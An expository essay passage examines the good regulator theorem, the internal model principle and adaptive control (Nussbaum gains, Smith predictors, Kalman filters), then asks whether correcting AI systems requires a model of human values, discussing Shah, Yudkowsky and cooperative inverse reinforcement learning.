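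A regulator may need some knowledge of the plant, because it may have to respond to features that differ from case to case. Suppose that half of all houses have crossed wires and one regulator must serve them all. The wiring now varies, so it belongs in S with the weather, and the best response depends on it. This is much less than the popular gloss requires. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) gives that gloss as the requirement that a regulator contain "a good approximation" of the system. If "a good approximation" means a model of how the plant responds to being acted on, the requirement doesn't follow from the proof.

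The gloss has spread to arguments about machine consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses people who cite the theorem to argue that a sophisticated regulator must contain a model, and that containing one is enough for experience. It rejects the second step but fully accepts the first. The cellar example shows that the first step is doubtful too, at least if "model" means anything that could bear on experience.

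### Feedback from the outcome

An ordinary thermostat is an awkward case for the theorem because it responds only to errors in temperature. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the resulting error. A cow has both kinds: one centre in its brain raises heat production after the blood has cooled, but its nervous system also senses cold at the skin, so in a stream of icy air its blood temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since some error must occur before it can act, and they concentrate on control by causes.

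The internal model principle is about error-driven regulation, which Conant and Ashby set aside. The two results don't contradict each other. An integral controller removes the error from a constant disturbance only after a period of error, and each new disturbance would cause another such period.

Conant and Ashby claim that their theorem covers both kinds. Richard Kennaway, in a comment on Harwood's post, objected that the theorem doesn't apply to a room thermostat, because a thermostat measures the outcome Z and not S. Harwood replied that one can unroll the loop into a series of moments, with the temperature at one moment influencing the response at the next. Kennaway wasn't persuaded, partly because a thermostat has no natural time step. Unrolling also conflicts with the proof's assumption that the probabilities of the states are fixed, because each response changes the probabilities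 of the next state.

### From "equivalent to a model" to storing one

Several people have doubted that the theorem's proof supports its title. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he had only "a guess about the essential core" of the theorem (quoted in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*). Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, since it excludes the unnecessarily complex ones. Thobani adds that a noisy regulator may be easier to build than a noiseless one, so calling the noiseless one "simplest" is also questionable. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) objects that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

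Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He has two main complaints. Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that learns about the disturbance, but they prove the theorem for one that sees the system's state perfectly. Also, a regulator that only copies its input to its output would count as a model of whatever it copied.

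In his repair, he first gives the regulator data X in place of the state itself. If X determines the state, the proof still holds, and the best response depends on X only through the state. If X leaves the state uncertain, he maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy (he isn't sure that the result holds for entropy). The simplest optimal response then depends only on the posterior, the probability of each state given X. But this shows only that the regulator is *equivalent* to one that computes the posterior and then acts, and a lookup table from data to responses would do equally well.

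Wentworth adds a delay and a bottleneck to force the regulator to hold a model. The regulator sees X, stores some information M, and later receives more data Y before it responds. Y determines which task, or "game", the regulator faces. Storing information uses resources, so M should be as small as possible without making any later decision worse.

Suppose that M stores what tonight's forecast implies about tomorrow, and that the only choice tomorrow will be between "heat" and "off". The day will be either cold or mild, and one forecast makes cold 60% likely while another makes it 90% likely. If heating on a mild day is as bad as failing to heat on a cold one, either forecast leads to "heat", and M need not distinguish them. But if Y may reveal that the first mistake is four times as bad as the second, M must distinguish them, because heating would then be worthwhile only when the chance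 of cold exceeds 80%, and the two forecasts would lead to different choices.

Wentworth requires that, for any two different posteriors, some possible Y makes the best strategies differ. M must then distinguish every pair of posteriors. Because M is as small as possible, it distinguishes nothing else, so it corresponds one-to-one to the posterior. This makes M a model in a much more ordinary sense, and the constant regulator no longer qualifies. But M is still a model of S. The result covers what the regulator must remember about the state, and leaves open how it represents the effects of its own responses.

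The result also depends on the range of tasks, and a regulator with one fixed task needs to model much less. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that it is enough to model the utility that each policy would yield, and that a model of the environment seems less important. This would explain why model-free reinforcement learning works, since it learns which actions yield reward without learning to predict their effects. The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) similarly finds that the theorem's "model" is close to what model-free methods already learn. A commenter on *Some Remarks*, presumably Wentworth since he mentions his "own version", fully endorsed its view of the original theorem and at least somewhat endorsed the same view of his own.

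### Models that an observer reads in

Virgo and colleagues keep Conant and Ashby's claim that every good regulator has a model, but they weaken what counts as a model. In their interpretive sense, even a doorstop has one. Artificial life researchers have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. These agents look like counterexamples to Conant and Ashby, but they also have models in the interpretive sense.

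In the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, the environment is a function that takes the agent's action and returns a new state and a sensor reading. The model that the observer attributes to the agent therefore includes how the environment responds to action, which makes it a plant model. But the observer supplies this model, and the agent need not compute anything with it, so Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's practical lesson that designers must always begin by building a model.

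Thobani would not call this a model. For him, a model must make predictions that an agent uses to guide its behaviour, and he argues that the internal model principle doesn't guarantee a model in this sense either. In one of his examples, the exosystem is the road under a bicycle's front wheel, the controller is the suspension spring and the plant is the frame. The spring's length depends one-to-one on the height of the road, and once the road levels out, the frame stays level. Thobani argues that this system meets all of the principle's conditions, but that nobody could use the spring to predict the road, because the road has to push on it continuously.

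The example is somewhat contrived, because the frame counts as well regulated only when the road is already flat, and on a flat road a bicycle without a spring would do just as well. Thobani anticipates a different objection, that the principle should require a controller to keep mirroring the exosystem when cut off from it. He answers with the example of a rock containing a clock, such as regular radioactive emissions. A wave throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, depending on the wave's height, and later waves alternate between high and low. The rock's position shows how the sequence started and its clock gives the time, so someone who already knows the pattern of the waves can group the rock's states to match them from then on. This is a reason to doubt that "mirroring" captures what people usually mean by a model. It doesn't undermine the engineering result, because an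 integrator in a feedback loop does use its stored value to produce the control signal.

### Measuring shared information

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, makes the amount of model a number. He treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and the information shared by W and R is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

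the number of bits saved by describing the two together. R contains a model of W if M(W:R) is greater than zero. To judge how well R regulates, Ruffini compares the output x with the regulator on to the output with it off. The gap Δ is the difference in K between the two runs, and he proves that

Pr((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

for some constant C, when shorter programs are more probable beforehand. So if regulation makes the output much simpler, a pair that shares little information is a very improbable explanation of that output. K itself is uncomputable, but Ruffini suggests using an ordinary file compressor to estimate the gap.

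The cellar shows that this bound may imply little about a particular regulator. A program that always outputs "cellar" is only a few bits long, so it can share at most a few bits with the world. Yet switching it on can turn a thousand days of irregular temperatures into a constant, so a large gap is compatible with a regulator that contains almost no model. The bound still holds, because a world full of irregular weather is a very long explanation for a constant output. But Ruffini notes that his probability is conditional only on the run with the regulator on. Someone who has also seen the output with the regulator off already knows that the weather is irregular, and so no longer has reason to think the pair of world and regulator improbable.

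Ruffini writes that the internal model principle requires a copy of the exosystem, but no model of the plant beyond what the conditions for stabilising and observing the loop require. His own measure takes the plant and exosystem together. By that measure, a simple on-off thermostat shares information with the house because its rule reflects the fact that heating raises the temperature, even though it lacks the integrator needed for exact tracking. Ruffini thinks the original good regulator theorem also covers both plant and exosystem. The proof supports this for the plant's current state, but not for the plant's response to control.

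| Result | What is modelled | In which sense | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The state S that the regulator must answer | The response is a function of S, possibly a constant | The regulator sees S; fixed probabilities for S; lowest outcome entropy; no needless randomness |
| Wentworth | The probabilities of S, given early data | Stored information corresponds one-to-one to the posterior | Highest expected utility; two rounds of data; minimal storage; a rich range of later tasks |
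| Virgo and colleagues | The environment, including its response to actions | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs, possibly trivial ones | Agent and environment stay in a good set from some starting state |
| Ruffini | Plant and exosystem together | Shared algorithmic information | Output simpler with the regulator on than off; shorter programs more probable |
| Internal model principle | The exosystem's dynamics | The controller's states mirror the exosystem's | Exact tracking by error feedback; internal stability; detectability |

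### Choosing "the system" in alignment

Anyone who applies the theorem to AI must decide what the system S is, and people have chosen differently. A comment on Harwood's post treats the European Commission and its AI Office as the regulator, and all AI development affecting Europe as the system. The commenter notes that the assumption of perfect knowledge fails, since companies assess themselves and laws take years to draft. A comment on Wentworth's post treats the AI as the regulator and concludes that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. The European example is a correction loop and the neural network is in an action loop, so conclusions about one don't carry over to the other.

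Even if S is the AI itself, the theorem doesn't show that developers need a model of how the AI will respond to training. S would be the AI's present dispositions, R the possible changes to its training, and Z its later behaviour. If developers could see the present dispositions, which is a generous assumption, the best correction would be a function of them. How training changes the AI would be part of ψ, which the theorem takes as given.

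S could also be the AI's outputs, and the regulator a filter that releases or blocks each one. A filter that blocks everything always produces the same outcome, so the outcome's entropy is zero and the filter is a perfect regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure, even though it is useless. Ruling it out requires a criterion for which outcomes are good, and the proof doesn't include one.

The claim that an AI needs a model of human values comes closest to the theorem when the AI is the regulator and S is what the people it affects want on a given occasion. The best action is then a function of what they want. That function is constant if one action suits everybody. To compute it, the AI must be able to observe what people want, which is much of the difficulty in alignment. The proof also requires that the AI's actions not change the probabilities of S, so it doesn't apply to a recommender system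 that changes its users' tastes.

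## How much a regulator must know about the system it controls

A designer needs to know something about the plant, although the internal model principle specifies little about it and the good regulator theorem takes its response as given. Even for the integral controller in the worked example, the designer had to know that b was between 0 and 2.5. How much the designer needs to know depends mostly on whether the plant settles by itself, how quickly it responds and how good the control has to be.

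### The sign of the response

A stable plant settles at some output whenever its input stays constant. Its steady-state gain is the distance the output eventually moves for each unit of input. In the worked example,

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + b·u(t),

a constant u brings the output to 2b·u, so the steady-state gain is 2b.

For a stable linear plant with one input and one output, the designer needs to know little more than the sign of this gain to track a constant target. Logemann, Ryan and Townley (1999), in *Integral Control of Linear Systems with Actuator Nonlinearities*, state the principle that an integral controller brings the error to zero if its gain has the same sign as the plant's steady-state gain and is small enough. They add that this still holds when the heater or valve saturates, provided the target is within reach.

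A small gain works because the plant settles before the control signal changes much. The integrator then behaves almost as if the output were always 2b·u. With an integral gain of g, each step multiplies the error by about 1 − 2bg, so the error shrinks if b and g have the same sign and grows if their signs differ.

The designer can find the sign by raising the input a little and waiting to see where the output settles. In 1976, Davison based a design method called the tuning regulator on this. Chen and Simpson-Porco (2023), in *Data-Driven Output Regulation using Single-Gain Tuning Regulators*, describe the single-input procedure that inspired it, in which the engineer picks the sign, starts with a tiny gain and raises it slowly until the tracking is good enough. The engineer doesn't need to know the plant's equations, or even how many variables they contain. Simpson-Porco (2023), in *The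 Return of the Tuning Regulator*, gives the example of North American power grids, which have used integral control to balance supply and demand, area by area, since about 1950. According to him, more than 70 years of research literature contained no formal analysis of the dynamics.

If the sign is wrong, feedback makes things worse. With b = −1 and g = 0.2, deviations in the worked example follow the roots of

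λ² − 1.5λ + 0.3 = 0,

and the larger root is 1.26. The error grows by about 26% a step and doubles every three steps. Cutting the gain to 0.01 slows the growth to about 2% a step, but no positive gain stops it. In the correction loop, the equivalent is training that moves an AI the opposite way from the one its developers intend.

### Several inputs, and targets that move

With several inputs and outputs, the steady-state gain becomes a matrix, and knowing the sign of each entry is no longer enough. For example, in two rooms with badly routed ducts, each unit of heat from a room's own heater might warm that room by 1 degree and the other by 2, so every entry in the matrix is positive. Suppose each room has its own integral controller, and room A is a degree too cold while room B is a degree too warm. A's controller turns its heater up by one unit and B's turns its heater down by one. Room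 A gains 1 degree from its own heater and loses 2 from B's, so it gets colder, and the difference between the rooms grows.

Davison's remedy is to multiply the errors by the inverse of the gain matrix before integrating them. Here the inverse sends each room's error mainly to the other room's heater. The inverse can be approximate. Simpson-Porco's condition for a small enough gain to work is that the true matrix times the designer's approximate inverse has only eigenvalues with positive real parts. With one input, the designer only has to get the sign of the gain right.

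If the target oscillates, timing also matters. The plant in the worked example delays a 24-step cycle by about two steps. If it delayed the cycle by ten more, its response would come half a cycle late, and a push meant to raise the output would take effect when the output needed to be lowered, even though the steady-state gain would still be positive. Davison's regulator therefore uses the plant's frequency response at each frequency in the exosystem. For a single-input plant, this consists of two numbers, how much the plant amplifies that frequency and how much it delays it.

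Engineers can measure these numbers by experiment. They need more of them when the controller has to handle more frequencies, but they still don't need to know how many variables the plant contains. Davison's original version is laborious because the engineer adds one loop per frequency and has to measure the plant again after each addition. Chen and Simpson-Porco compute all the gains from measurements on the untouched plant and leave only one number to tune.

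### What ignorance of size costs

A designer who knows only the sign of b has to keep the gain g low. The worked loop is stable as long as g·b is between 0 and 0.5. If b might be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, g has to stay below 0.25, and 0.2 is a reasonable choice. When the target rises by 1 per step, the error settles at 0.5/(g·b), so with g = 0.2 the output lags by 5 if b turns out to be 0.5.

If the designer had known that b was 0.5, a gain of 0.8 would have kept the same margin of stability (g·b = 0.4) and cut the lag to 1.25. With b = 2, the same gain would produce oscillations that grow by about 45% a step. So in this range, not knowing b makes the lag up to four times as long.

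A higher gain reduces lag but can make oscillations last longer. At g·b = 0.4, oscillations after a jump in the target shrink by only about 5% a step, compared with 23% at g·b = 0.1. Someone who cares more about smooth settling than about tracking ramps might prefer the lower gain even if they knew b exactly.

### When even the sign is unknown

Low-gain control requires a plant that settles by itself. Another line of work allows unstable plants and uses large gains instead. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, introduce it with the simplest case,

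ẏ = ay + bu,

where the controller knows neither number and must bring y to zero. If b is positive, the rule u = −ky works for any k greater than a/b. The controller can't compute that threshold, so it raises k until the output dies out:

k̇ = y².

The gain k grows quickly while the output is large and stops growing once the output is zero.

This rule uses the control direction, here the sign of b. For higher-order plants, the relevant sign is that of the immediate response, which can differ from that of the eventual response. For example, pumping cold water into a boiler can lower the water level at first, because it collapses steam bubbles, and then raise it. The high-gain theory excludes plants like this.

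In 1983 A. S. Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every such first-order plant without knowing the sign of b. Nussbaum (1983), in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*, proved him wrong in the same year. In the version that Berger and colleagues present, the controller sets

u = N(k)·y, with N(k) = k² cos k and k̇ = y².

As k grows, N(k) alternates between positive and negative values of increasing size. The controller pushes one way, then the other way harder, and so on. Berger and colleagues prove that this always ends by following the square of the output, which satisfies

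y² = y₀² + 2b∫N(k)dk + 2a(k − k₀),

where the integral runs from the starting value k₀ to the current value k. Suppose that k grew without limit. The average of N over that range would swing to ever larger positive and negative values, so for either sign of b the right-hand side would eventually become negative. A square can't be negative, so k must stop at some finite value. Since k adds up y², the output must die out too.

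While the controller pushes the wrong way, it drives the output further from zero. For ẏ = y + bu, with y starting at 1 and k at 0, the output peaks at 2.3 before going to zero if b = 1. If b = −1, it peaks at 7.1, and the control signal reaches about 140. A controller designed for b = −1 could have used u = 2y, and neither signal would have exceeded its starting value. The Nussbaum controller ends with N(k) at about 37, although anything above 1 would have been enough. Its final k encodes the right direction, so the controller ends up with information the designer lacked.

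The proof also assumes that the plant can take inputs of any size. Suppose that b = −1 and the input can't exceed 3 in either direction. The output passes 3 before the controller settles on the right direction, and then no permitted input is strong enough to bring it back. The controller that knew the sign of b would easily have kept the output under control within the same input limit.

Engineers have criticized these transients. Gong, Pin and colleagues, in *A Novel Parameter-dependent Input Normalization-based Direct MRAC with Unknown Control Direction*, say that poor transients make Nussbaum's technique "inadmissible" in practice. They are promoting an alternative, but they compare it with a Nussbaum controller in a simulation where the plant's sign flips after 400 seconds. Both controllers regained the target, and the new one overshot less. *Novel Nussbaum-Type Function based Safe Adaptive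 Distributed Consensus Control* (2022) also warns of dramatic early shocks from functions that grow exponentially.

A little knowledge of the plant helps a lot here. *Relaxing the high-frequency gain sign assumption in direct model reference adaptive control* describes a controller that needs a lower bound on the size of b. It estimates b directly, switches direction at most once, and performed much better than the Nussbaum controller in simulations.

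Willems and Byrnes (1984), in *Global adaptive stabilization in the absence of information*, extended Nussbaum's idea from first-order plants to linear plants of any order n that have n − 1 stable zeros, a condition that excludes the boiler. In 1985 Bengt Mårtensson proved a much more general result, that to stabilise a linear plant it is enough to know how many internal variables some stabilising controller would need. This suggests that a linear regulator can start with almost no knowledge of the plant, although the theorem guarantees only that the output will eventually settle and does not cover how it behaves before then.

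Ilchmann and Ryan (2006) warn in *Adaptive and non-adaptive control without identification* that even small measurement noise can drive k up without limit, because k adds up squares. Their remedy is to accept a small error λ and freeze k whenever the error is below λ. The controller then needs no internal model of the reference and can follow any reference whose size and rate of change are bounded. Researchers have used this method to control the acidity of a biogas reactor. So an engineer who accepts a small error needs to know little about the plant or the reference signal, provided the plant has the right structure and can withstand the search.

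### Unstable plants

Unstable plants are harder for a controller whose gains are fixed in advance. Change the worked plant so that it amplifies its own output:

y(t+1) = 1.2y(t) + b·u(t).

Integral action alone now fails for every gain of either sign. A proportional controller u = ke stabilises the plant only if k·b is between 0.2 and 2.2. The stable plant had only an upper limit because it settles even without control. If b may vary by more than a factor of 11, no single k works for every value. With 2 in place of 1.2, k·b must be between 1 and 3, so the designer must know b to within a factor of three.

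In this case, designing a fixed proportional controller requires rough knowledge of the plant's size, and this knowledge must be more accurate the faster the plant diverges without control. A more elaborate fixed controller can work over a wider range of sizes, and an adaptive one can search for a suitable gain, though the search causes transients.

### Delays and prediction

A long delay doesn't prevent a stable plant from reaching a constant target, but it requires a lower integral gain, so the plant gets there more slowly. For a plant with a steady-state gain of 1, a lag of τ and a delay of h, Logemann and colleagues show that the loop is stable for integral gains up to 1/(h + τ). With a lag of ten minutes, a half-hour delay reduces this guaranteed limit from 0.1 to 0.025 per minute. A loop without saturation tolerates higher gains. In the worked example with b = 1, a ten-step delay lowers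 the maximum gain from 0.5 to about 0.064, so the usual gain of 0.2 would make the loop unstable.

A plant model can recover much of this speed. The Smith predictor, which O. J. M. Smith proposed in 1957, runs two simulations of the plant inside the controller, one with the delay and one without. The controller acts on the output of the simulation without the delay, so it can respond to the expected effect of its actions without waiting for the delay. It also adds the difference between the plant's real output and the delayed simulation's output, which corrects for disturbances and errors in the model.

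If the model is exact, the delay does not affect the loop's stability. The worked plant can use a gain of 0.2 again, and after a jump in the target its output follows the same path as before, ten steps late. At this gain the loop stays stable as long as the true b is within 65% of the model's value. But no controller can make its actions take effect sooner, so on a ramp the output is 12.5 behind, the old lag of 2.5 plus 10 from the delay.

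In this form the predictor works only for stable plants, since any mismatch between an unstable plant and its simulation would keep growing. Yet prediction matters most for unstable plants. If inputs to the plant with the factor 1.2 take five steps or more to arrive, no proportional gain can stabilise it. The controller has to account for inputs it has sent that haven't arrived yet, and a predictor with a plant model does this directly.

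A person balancing a pole faces a similar problem, because the pole is unstable and nerves are slow. The forward models that Bin and colleagues review predict the result of a given command, much as the undelayed simulation does in a Smith predictor. Some neuroscientists have proposed that the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, works as a Smith predictor. Neuroscientists also study inverse models, which compute the command for a wanted movement. The factor of 1/10 in the open-loop cruise control is an example of an inverse model. McNamee and Wolpert, in *Internal Models in Biological Control*, say that the ability to build models of the body and its surroundings "can be crucial" for optimising flexible and robust behaviour. Their claim is about moving well, and simpler movements could still be made without such a model.

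### Optimal control under noise

Now suppose that random disturbances hit the plant and that the sensor is noisy. The controller has to weight each reading according to how reliable it is. For linear plants with Gaussian noise, the best method is the Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one. At every step, the filter predicts the output from its previous estimate and the control signal, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading.

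Suppose the disturbance and the sensor noise in the worked plant each have a variance of 1. The filter predicts the state as 0.5 times its last estimate plus b·u, then moves that prediction 53% of the way to the sensor reading. The error of the resulting estimate has a variance of 0.53, compared with 1 for the raw reading.

The benefit is smaller for control. If the target is zero and there is no penalty on the input, the best input makes the predicted next output zero. The output then has a variance of 1.13, compared with 1.33 without control. Since the prediction is always zero, the filter reduces to multiplying each reading by −0.27/b. The designer needs a plant model to find that number, but the controller doesn't run one.

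The running copy becomes useful again when the performance measure penalizes control effort, when inputs arrive late or when the plant has variables that the sensor doesn't measure. An optimal controller, however it is built, must then respond to its readings exactly as the filter-based controller would, but a controller that only has to be good enough can respond differently.

The filter can also contain the exosystem. If the designer adds an unknown constant disturbance to the simulated plant, the filter estimates it by adding up past prediction errors, which gives the controller integral action.

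A controller that relies on a model can fail when the model is slightly wrong. In 1978 John Doyle showed that some optimal controllers built on Kalman filters become unstable after an arbitrarily small change in the plant's gain. An integral controller with a low gain performs worse on the plant it was designed for, but it may tolerate a plant that is several times more or less responsive than expected.

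### Nonlinear plants

In the linear case, the designer can treat the two kinds of model separately. The exosystem determines which signals the controller must generate, and the plant determines only which gains keep the loop stable. This separation is not possible for most nonlinear plants.

Add a cubic term to the worked plant:

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.1y(t)³ + b·u(t).

To keep the output exactly on a target r, the controller must supply

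b·u(t) = r(t+1) − 0.5r(t) − 0.1r(t)³.

Suppose r is a sinusoid with a period of 24 steps. The cube of a sinusoid contains a second sinusoid at three times the frequency, because sin³θ = (3 sin θ − sin 3θ)/4. The controller must therefore also generate an 8-step cycle, although nothing in the exosystem has that period. If the extra term were a square, the controller would need a constant and a 12-step cycle instead. For a nonlinearity that isn't a polynomial, there may be infinitely many extra frequencies, in which case no finite set of oscillators is enough. The general reason the linear design fails is that the steady-state behaviour of a nonlinear plant is a nonlinear function of the exosystem's signals (*Nonadaptive Output Regulation of Second-Order Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, 2025).

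A designer could compute the necessary input from the plant's equations and apply it directly, but *Nonparametric Steady-State Learning for Nonlinear Output Feedback Regulation* (2024) notes that this requires perfect knowledge of both the plant and the exosystem. An internal model is meant to reproduce the same input from the error. The designer still has to know what kind of signal the model should produce, and that now depends partly on the plant.

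The plant's hidden variables may keep moving while the controller holds the output on target, and the input needed to hold it there may depend on them. *Nonlinear Internal Models for Output Regulation*, by Byrnes and Isidori, drops the older assumption that these leftover dynamics come to rest and requires only that, together with the exosystem, they end up in a bounded set. *"Class-Type" Identification-Based Internal Models in Multivariable Nonlinear Output Regulation* (2018) concludes that the internal model must in general combine the dynamics of the exosystem with the leftover dynamics of the plant, so the distinction between the two becomes meaningless to the designer.

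The order of the design steps also becomes a problem. The internal model has to match the loop's steady behaviour, which depends on the stabilising part of the controller, but the designer has to choose that part for a loop that already includes the internal model. *Output Regulation by Postprocessing Internal Models* (2021) calls this the chicken-egg dilemma and explains why it does not arise for linear plants. The steady signals of a linear loop contain only the exosystem's frequencies, whatever gains stabilise it, so the designer knows those frequencies in advance.

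A regulator can hold even a nonlinear plant at a constant target without containing a model of the plant, because a loop that settles at such a target needs only a constant input, which an integrator can supply. Simpson-Porco uses this to extend low-gain integral control to nonlinear plants. The plant must settle for every constant input. If it has only one input, it is then enough that the steady output always rises, or always falls, as the input increases, at a rate that never approaches zero. If the output instead rises to a peak and then falls, the response changes sign beyond the peak, and a controller pushed past it will drive the output further from the target.

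Ruffini notes that, beyond such cases, the linear principle generally has no complete counterpart without assumptions about the plant's structure. Some recent designs learn the necessary input while the loop runs. *Nonparametric Steady-State Learning for Nonlinear Output Feedback Regulation* describes a "generic" internal model that doesn't require a formula for that input, as long as some generator for it exists. Such a controller learns a model of the input that this plant needs for this family of signals, and nobody could extract a separate model of the plant or the exosystem from it.

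## The view that correction requires a model of human values

A control engineer usually starts with a target value that somebody has already chosen, and finds the error by subtracting the measured output from it. People who correct an AI have no such value. To push its behaviour towards what people want, something in the correction loop must represent what people want, at least well enough to tell a better output from a worse one. Those who think that correction requires a model of human values start from this point, and add that the comparison must also work in situations nobody has judged yet, because a capable AI will meet and create many of them.

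### Shah's car without sensors

Shah's extreme example of open-loop control is a car programmed to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles with no sensors. Someone who could perfectly predict the weather, the traffic and the friction of every stretch of road could work out all the steering in advance. But any real prediction would contain errors, which would compound along the way.

Shah compares the sensorless car to ambitious value learning, in which an AI learns a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome) and relies on it from then on. The function would have to score outcomes well even in circumstances no one has thought of. He proposes feedback as the remedy, which here means collecting information about what people want while the AI acts. He concludes that any alignment proposal should have some way of learning what people want in radically different circumstances,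 though the AI needn't consult them every few steps.

This is partly an argument against relying on a finished model of values. It supports a weaker version of the view, that information about values must keep reaching the AI. But Shah mentions two difficulties that make feedback less of a substitute for a model. One is that people may be unable to judge what a very capable AI proposes. He is fairly optimistic about this, because people will probably have settled the simple questions by the time the open ones are that hard, and AI tools could help them with the rest.

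The other difficulty, which seems more serious, is that in alignment even the human does not know the goal, whereas the car's programmer knows where Los Angeles is. People discover what they want partly by living through new situations, and someone can manipulate them while they do. A person who reports an error may therefore be comparing the AI's behaviour with a target that she would reject on reflection. Shah concludes that we also have to manage how people learn what they want.

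### The complexity of value

In *Complexity of value* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason to expect the target to be hard to represent. He argues that the preferences of an AI that must do the right thing "without further looking at humans" would have to contain a large amount of information. He illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These don't seem to reduce to one another. A weak optimiser for happiness might give people more freedom because freedom makes them a little happier, but a powerful one would find a more direct method, such as filling the world with brains fixed at maximum happiness.

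He argues that values consist of many independent facts, that no simple principle generates those facts, and that leaving out a small part can destroy most of the value. To support the first claim, he imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. It proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a person living in a simulation. Each answer reveals a further preference that the earlier explanations did not imply.

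For the last part, he supposes that an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95%, because the missing bytes might be the ones requiring that somebody exists to experience the happiness. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, has a similar example. A superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty might repeat one "best" day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this outcome is plausible, and use it only to show that having almost all of our values may not be enough.

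Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he says has a simple core that carries over from one problem to the next. Natural selection trained our ancestors to find fruit and avoid snakes, yet their descendants worked out general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that gives good answers on problems A, B and C may still fail on D. This is the strongest reason to think past verdicts are not enough.

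The claim that no simple principle generates our values is the least secure. Yudkowsky supports it by noting that most long strings of data can't be compressed much by any method, and he concedes that there is no central demonstration. But human values come from evolution and culture rather than a random draw, and those processes may have left regularities that a learner could find.

The fragility argument also assumes that the AI gets no further look at humans, which makes it an open-loop controller, like the sensorless car. In a correction loop, people can supply the missing 50 bytes when they notice the result. The argument still applies to what happens before they notice, and to any loss they cannot notice.

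### Machines that infer preferences

If nobody can write values down, a machine might learn them. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a formal specification could fit human intentions poorly, and discusses systems that learn what to value from labelled examples. Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would make a person's behaviour sensible. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note that a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

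Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, therefore describe a game in which a human and a robot share one reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here, s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the two players' actions, and θ is the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and learns more about it from what the human does.

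In one of their examples, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. The robot then estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. If θ is really 0.52, these are worth 46.8, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. When θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, the human does better by making one of each, which leads the robot to make 50 of each. At 0.52, she loses 0.04 on her own two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. So a person who wants to be understood should sometimes act differently from someone working alone, and a robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone will misread her.

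Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. This belief plays much the same role as the posterior that Wentworth's repaired regulator has to store. R is defined for every state, including those that neither player has seen, so what the robot learns about θ applies to new cases and is more than a record of past verdicts.

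The designers, however, have to supply R and the set of possible θs, and the assistant can't learn people's real values if they lie outside that set. The game also assumes that θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference change over repeated rounds, while the assistant still sees only the human's actions. But the human in these games always knows her current preference, so the games don't address Shah's worry that she may not know the goal.

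*AssistanceZero* (2025) names two practical obstacles. Planning while uncertain about the reward takes a great deal of computation, and the assistant needs a model of how people respond to its actions. In a human study, its assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed in a building task. This is some evidence that the method works when the goal is a structure somebody wants to build, but human values are a much broader target.

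A more basic objection is that there may be no θ to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's idea that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can rank them. If he is right, people have no single utility function, and a robot that is uncertain about which one they have wrongly assumes that one exists. This is a stronger objection to the usual mathematics than to the view itself, because a model of values could represent conflicts that have no best resolution. But such a model would give no definite verdict in some cases, and the loop would then have no definite error to correct.

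### Present verdicts and the law behind them

If the internal model principle applied to the correction loop, it would make the view more precise by requiring the controller to contain the rule by which people's values produce verdicts on new cases, not just a list of their present verdicts. Such a list is like the level an integrator stores, which is enough for a constant target but leaves a large error when the target keeps moving.

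Suppose a family has told its household assistant not to read the daughter's diary, letters or text messages. These rules do not settle whether the assistant may tell her parents what it has inferred from her grocery orders. Someone who understood why the family objected to those things could make a reasonable guess. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky believes, a model of them would also have to be large, given Wonham's lower bound on the number of states in the controller.

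The analogy is imperfect because an exosystem runs by itself, with its present state determining its next one. People apply their values only when a case arises, and the cases come from the rest of the world. If values are treated as the exosystem, a literal copy of it would have to predict which cases will arise as well as how people will judge them. The AI and its testers can usually see the case in front of them but can't see how people will judge it, so nobody thinks that alignment requires predicting the cases too.

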